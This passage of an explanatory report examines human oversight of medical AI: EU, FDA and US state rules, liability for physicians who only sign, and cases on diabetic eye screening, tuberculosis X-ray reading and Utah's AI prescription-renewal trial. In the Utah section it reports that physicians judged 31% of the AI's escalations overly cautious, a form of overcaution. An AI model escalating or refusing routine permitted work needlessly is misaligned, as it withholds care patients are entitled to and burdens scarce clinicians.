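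A reviewer still has to know the field to read the statement and its definitions, but these are usually much shorter than the proof, and the reviewer doesn't have to follow an argument that may be entirely new. A mathematician who would need months to check the proof might be able to check the statement in a day.

### Tests and limits in medicine

Dosage limits are the closest equivalent in a clinic. If the limit for a drug is 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, a program would allow a 12-kilogram child up to 180 milligrams and block a tenfold error every time. But if the nurse enters the child's weight in pounds, the program treats 26 pounds as 26 kilograms and allows 390 milligrams. She has to check the recorded weight, much as the mathematician has to check the definitions.

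Laboratory tests, unlike Lean, can give wrong results. Suppose a malaria test detects 95% of infections and gives a false positive in 5% of uninfected patients. If 5% of the patients tested have malaria, about half of the positive results are false. Even a true positive doesn't establish that malaria is causing the patient's illness. Where many people carry the parasite without symptoms, a child can test positive for malaria but have a fever caused by pneumonia.

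Other judgments, like the urgent referral of a tired 60-year-old, have no such check. No test or limit can show whether the nurse asked the right questions or whether the patient can afford the treatment. Staff can sometimes replace part of a judgment with a later measurement. For example, they could weigh the 60-year-old again in two weeks and refer him if he has lost more weight. The nurse can check that herself, but if he has cancer, waiting delays the diagnosis by two weeks. Other decisions depend on what the patient wants, so no test can show whether a frail woman should accept months of unpleasant treatment for a small chance of living longer.

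## Rules that require a human reviewer where none is available

When no test can show whether a medical decision is right, the law usually relies on a qualified person to check it. The main rules in Europe and the United States describe what that person must know and be free to do. None of them sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of reviews per person, so a hospital with one overworked physician can formally comply.

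### What the rules demand of the reviewer

The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk AI systems, which include most medical devices containing AI. *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. *Article 26* requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

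A regulator could argue that a physician with two minutes per care plan lacks the necessary support, but the Act gives no figure for how much support is enough. It sets a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for police and border control.

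These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law now in force, moved the start date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Those uses include sorting emergency patients by urgency. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives 2 August 2028, but that date is uncertain for medical devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the Omnibus kept them under the high-risk rules, while another firm, Osborne Clarke, describes a separate proposal under which those rules would no longer apply to them directly.

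In the United States, software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from this exemption because clinicians are unlikely to have enough time for such a review.

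The FDA thus considers how urgent a decision is, but not how many decisions the clinician has to make that day. For example, it does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment for a clinician to review, revise and finalise. The same reasoning might apply to the rural clinic's care-plan software. The clinic's patients would then have neither a regulator's assessment of the software nor a proper review by a physician.

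In some states, an insurer can refuse to pay for care only if a person makes that decision. California requires that person to be a licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue and considers the patient's own history. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgment. Signing denials in bulk, as Cigna's doctors did, would not meet the duty to consider each patient. California also sets deadlines for insurers' decisions, which protect patients from delay but put more pressure on reviewers.

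| Rule | Competence | Time per review | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Necessary competence, training and authority | No minimum | No limit |
| FDA guidance | Health professional who can review the basis for the advice | No minimum, but urgent uses lose the exemption | No limit |
| California's law on insurance denials | Licensed and competent in the clinical issue | No minimum | No limit |

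Lawmakers could limit how many cases each reviewer handles, as the US does by capping cytology screeners at 100 slides a day. An insurer whose reviewers reach the limit can approve the remaining claims so that those patients get treated, but a clinic's patients have to wait.

Utah officials published a draft law in November 2026 that defines review more precisely. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that a licensed provider would have to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. The draft also lists five practices that don't count as meaningful review. It has separate categories for systems that act under an approved protocol before a clinician reviews their output and those that act without meaningful review. A clinic with no reviewer could then use a system that the state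 classifies as autonomous, instead of finding someone to sign off on its output.

### Whether a physician should answer for every decision

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, wants them to remain central to care. The framework it published with the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026 treats human connection, clinical judgment and stewardship of technology as physicians' lasting responsibilities (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, argues that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine, and doubts that anyone with chest pain would want an AI model to treat them in an emergency room.

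That argument is persuasive where a physician is available, but it gives no guidance for a clinic without one. An opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA*, co-written by the former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel, disputes the argument even for well-staffed hospitals. According to Owens, the piece argues that keeping people in the loop may worsen outcomes, and that autonomous AI will probably be ready for some medical tasks by 2030. In some trials, physicians with AI advice scored far below the AI alone, which supports the first point, but those trials used written cases. In Kano, where physicians examined the patients, a model's advice barely reduced the errors in health workers' plans.

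Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, accept that AI may match or exceed doctors at diagnosis, but they defend the physician's role in choosing treatment. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they argue that this choice means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept, and that someone must answer for it. In their view, a clinician who is accountable for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

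Parsons and Rodman add that this ownership is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in its outcome. The physician with 120 plans has a stake in all of them but time to reason about fewer than half. A stake can also distort a doctor's judgment, as in the thyroid example, where approving an unnecessary biopsy was safer for the doctor than overruling the software. Software has no stake in the outcome, but the company that sells it does if the law makes the company pay for errors. However, a company cannot easily sit down with a frail patient and work out which risks she would accept.

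Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that putting a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Doctors already work at the limits of their time and attention, and the policy also expects them to find errors in systems whose workings they cannot see. Part of this shift is fair, because a developer can't know that a patient has stopped taking her tablets, and someone at the clinic has to check whether the advice fits her. That justifies asking clinicians to supply local facts, but not expecting them to discover that the model systematically gets a dose wrong. Some systems also have no developer who has accepted medical responsibility. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that hospitals often build their own risk scores, and that primary care uses general-purpose language models that nobody regulates as medical devices.

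Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's really in the loop?* that human oversight offers symbolic reassurance more than substantive protection. They say that even a conscientious reviewer, working alone, may not notice harms that fall on particular groups of patients. They also consider it unrealistic to assume that a person is always available where clinicians have very large caseloads, as in many poorer countries, and think this assumption may even add to the risk. They propose giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems and making institutions liable for them.

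Clinical officers in Kenya and very experienced radiologists both rejected a substantial share of the wrong advice they received, so human review is not always symbolic. A community board could stop a system that repeatedly fails one group of patients, but it wouldn't catch an individual error such as a tenfold overdose. It would also need someone to analyse the results, and rural areas lack that expertise too.

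In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that physicians are poorly prepared for their role in governing medical AI. According to a summary in The Regulatory Review, *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he proposes giving clinicians clear and limited tasks while they remain in the loop. In the longer run, he wants developers to test some systems with minimal clinician oversight, so that places with little medical expertise can use them. Experts would then audit random samples.

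This suits places with few reviewers because it uses experts' time once, to test a system that many clinics share, instead of at every visit. The main objection comes from one of Price's own examples, an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed elsewhere because it had learned features of the building's equipment and surroundings instead of signs of disease. Sample audits would reveal such a failure only after it had affected patients. That may be acceptable for a narrow task with a later confirming test, but it is much harder to accept for a whole care plan.

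### Who is liable when the reviewer only signs

Suppose the physician signs a plan without reading it, the plan contains a tenfold overdose, and a child dies. In a US malpractice case, the family would generally have to show that she owed the child a duty of care, that she fell below the standard expected of a physician, and that this failure caused the death. Her signature would help to establish the duty. Signing without reading would probably fall below the standard. Causation would be fairly easy to show, since reading the dose would have revealed the mistake. If the error could not be seen in the plan, as with an unrecorded allergy, she could argue that a careful reading would not have prevented the death.

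The physician's workload is unlikely to excuse her, but it could be evidence against an employer that gave her four hours for ten hours of work. The software company can point to her signature and argue that it supplied advice and a qualified physician made the decision. US courts have long accepted a related argument from drug makers, who can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing physician.

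The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person takes the blame for a system she had little control over. If the physician misses 20 dangerous errors in every 1,000 plans, as in the first example, and signs 6,000 plans a year, she approves 120 dangerous errors a year. A rule that requires her signature without giving her time to review the plans lets the employer and the developer blame her for each one.

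Lawmakers can change this by making the company liable as well. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, so an injured patient can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. Owens reports that the question of who would be liable for AI errors remains largely unaddressed in the United States.

Utah's prescription trial with the company Doctronic left patients' legal remedies intact, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that it could not be held liable for malpractice and limited damages to 200 dollars or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewal decisions, because the company was in effect exercising clinical judgment. According to Medical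 Economics (2026), Doctronic has a malpractice policy that covers its AI. Insurance means that someone can pay a patient's claim, but a family in a poor country may still find it impractical to sue a foreign software company.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a person notices loss of sight, and early treatment prevents much of the blindness. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it allowed to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the images. Clinic staff photograph both eyes. The software then displays an instruction to refer the patient to an eye specialist or repeat the screening in a year, or a message that the photographs aren't good enough.

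The FDA's evidence came from a trial by Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) with 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Existing staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after four hours of training. The trial therefore tested the system with the people who would use it, much as Price recommends. The reference standard was grading by a specialist reading centre, which used more detailed images. Among the 819 patients in the analysis, the software detected 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease (87%) and wrongly flagged 65 of the other 621 (10%).

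Specialists still see everyone the software flags and those whose photographs it can't grade. Patients who have already been diagnosed with retinopathy or have symptoms such as persistent vision loss need a specialist from the start. No person checks the negative results. In the trial, these included 25 patients whose disease the software had missed. Annual screening gives the software another chance to find such cases. A negative result also doesn't rule out eye diseases that the system doesn't look for, such as glaucoma.

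Later trials suggest a large gain in access. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young Americans with diabetes either to AI screening at their diabetes clinic or to a referral for an ordinary eye examination. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an examination, compared with 22% of the referral group. But only 64% of those the AI flagged went on to see a specialist, so screening without a reviewer did not resolve the shortage at later stages of care. In a trial at a clinic in Bangladesh, Abràmoff and colleagues (2023) found that specialists completed about 40% more patient visits per hour when the AI screened patients first. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system, which is a reason to want independent trials.

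Clinic conditions can reduce this benefit. Beede and colleagues (2020) studied a different system, from Google, in Thai clinics. It rejected 21% of 1,838 images, partly because nurses had to take them in rooms that were poorly lit or not dark enough. Rejecting a blurred image avoids a guess, but the patient may then have to travel to a specialist for an examination that finds nothing wrong.

### Reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis

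In 2021 WHO accepted software in place of human readers for chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis. The recommendation also covers triage, in which clinics use an X-ray to decide which patients with symptoms need further tests. WHO made the recommendation conditional and rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Its reviewers compared three products with human readers and found that the software and the readers could both catch around 90% of cases, though false alarm rates varied widely between places.

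The software gives each X-ray a score, and the screening programme chooses the score above which a person needs a laboratory test of their sputum. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have tuberculosis, and the software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 30% of the others. The programme sends 90 people with the disease and 2,970 without it for testing, and leaves 10 people with the disease untested. The laboratory does 3,060 tests instead of 10,000, and no radiologist has to read an X-ray.

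The sputum test identifies most of the false alarms, and a health worker decides on treatment. A false alarm rate of 30% would be intolerable if each one led to months of drugs. Younger children still need a human reader because the recommendation doesn't cover them. People with symptoms and a low score may also need a clinician, since the cause could be something a tuberculosis score doesn't reflect, such as heart failure.

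Qin and colleagues (2021) tested five AI products for detecting tuberculosis on X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All five did better than the three local radiologists who read the same images. Used for triage, the software could have halved the number of laboratory tests while still finding at least 90% of the cases. But the threshold score that gives this result in Dhaka may work badly where more people have scars from earlier tuberculosis, so each programme has to choose its own from local test results.

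There is less evidence that patients do better. In a trial in Blantyre, Malawi, MacPherson and colleagues (2021) offered some adults with a cough an HIV test and a computer-read X-ray. The median time to tuberculosis treatment was one day for this group and 11 days for those given usual care. But few participants started treatment, and the HIV tests may have contributed to the difference.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

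In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, with less human review. No later test routinely confirms that a renewal was right. State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah can waive its own rules for approved trials. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic argues in its proposal that the need is greatest in rural areas, and notes that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county.

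The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how Doctronic's system renews prescriptions. A patient proves her identity and photographs her prescription label or pill bottle. The system checks the details against pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It passes complicated or contradictory cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one. It can't start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs.

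Before the trial, Doctronic's main evidence was its own comparison of its AI with clinicians in 500 online urgent-care consultations. The treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases. That is weak support for renewing prescriptions, which is a different task. The trial itself has to supply the missing evidence, with less review at each of three phases:

- Physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy.
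- They check every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards.
- They then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

If physicians found no serious errors among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250 patients without one, the upper limit would be about 0.24%, assuming that reviewers would notice every serious error and that the agreement's plan for the second phase is followed. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes that phase as a check of only 10% of cases. For the second phase alone, the upper limit would be 3% after 100 reviews without a serious error, compared with 0.3% after 1,000.

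The trial was still in its first phase after seven months. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the case when the first wanted more information, and at least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI sent the other 28% of cases to a physician for reasons that included new laboratory work and complications, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. Reviewers considered 31% of its clinical escalations overly cautious.

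At these rates, the third phase would still need physicians for 280 of every 1,000 requests, plus an audit of 36 to 72 renewals. That is about two-thirds less review than checking every request. Doctronic's founders have said they can adjust the system to approve more cases, which would save more time but could also remove escalations that protected patients.

The agreement rate is encouraging but doesn't establish that the AI is safe. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and they knew what the AI had recommended. They also judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so anything a patient left out was missing from both the AI's recommendation and the review. The state has started an independent review. About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious harm, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's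 *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but it had no robust evidence of benefit either.

The most serious medical objection is that information is missing. The list of about 190 drugs includes blood thinners. Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical licensing board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that these can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. A pharmacy record shows that a patient collected her tablets, but not that her kidneys have worsened or that she has become anaemic.

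The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy answers that ordinary renewals are often based on equally little information. Clinicians approve queues of requests with limited attention to recent tests, and pharmacists in most states can supply emergency refills from dispensing records alone. The comparison is fair, and it shows that the human review Utah is replacing was sometimes close to rubber-stamping. But the office concedes that recent test results matter most for chronic illness, and that a pharmacist may know the patient.

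The office therefore proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and similar drugs from the list. For blood thinners, it proposed asking patients about bleeding before each refill and requiring up-to-date laboratory results, a physician visit at about 90 days and a physician's review twice a year after that. It did not propose requiring access to the patient's full medical record, because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and many might lose access to the service. A patient who uses the AI because she can't find a physician may also be unable to arrange the 90-day visit, although a video appointment could help.

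The dispute over who should oversee the trial is partly about authority. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members called for an immediate suspension. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that the programme's five-member oversight board consisted of AI specialists, none of them doctors. Officials refused to suspend the programme because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That answer covers only the first phase, because in the second a patient may already be taking the medicine when the physician first sees the renewal.

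Utah expanded the programme before that second phase had produced results. In October 2026 it added trials of prescription refills, care plans for pelvic floor therapy and first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The new trials have outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). A first prescription is a harder test than a renewal because no clinician has already decided that the patient needs the drug.
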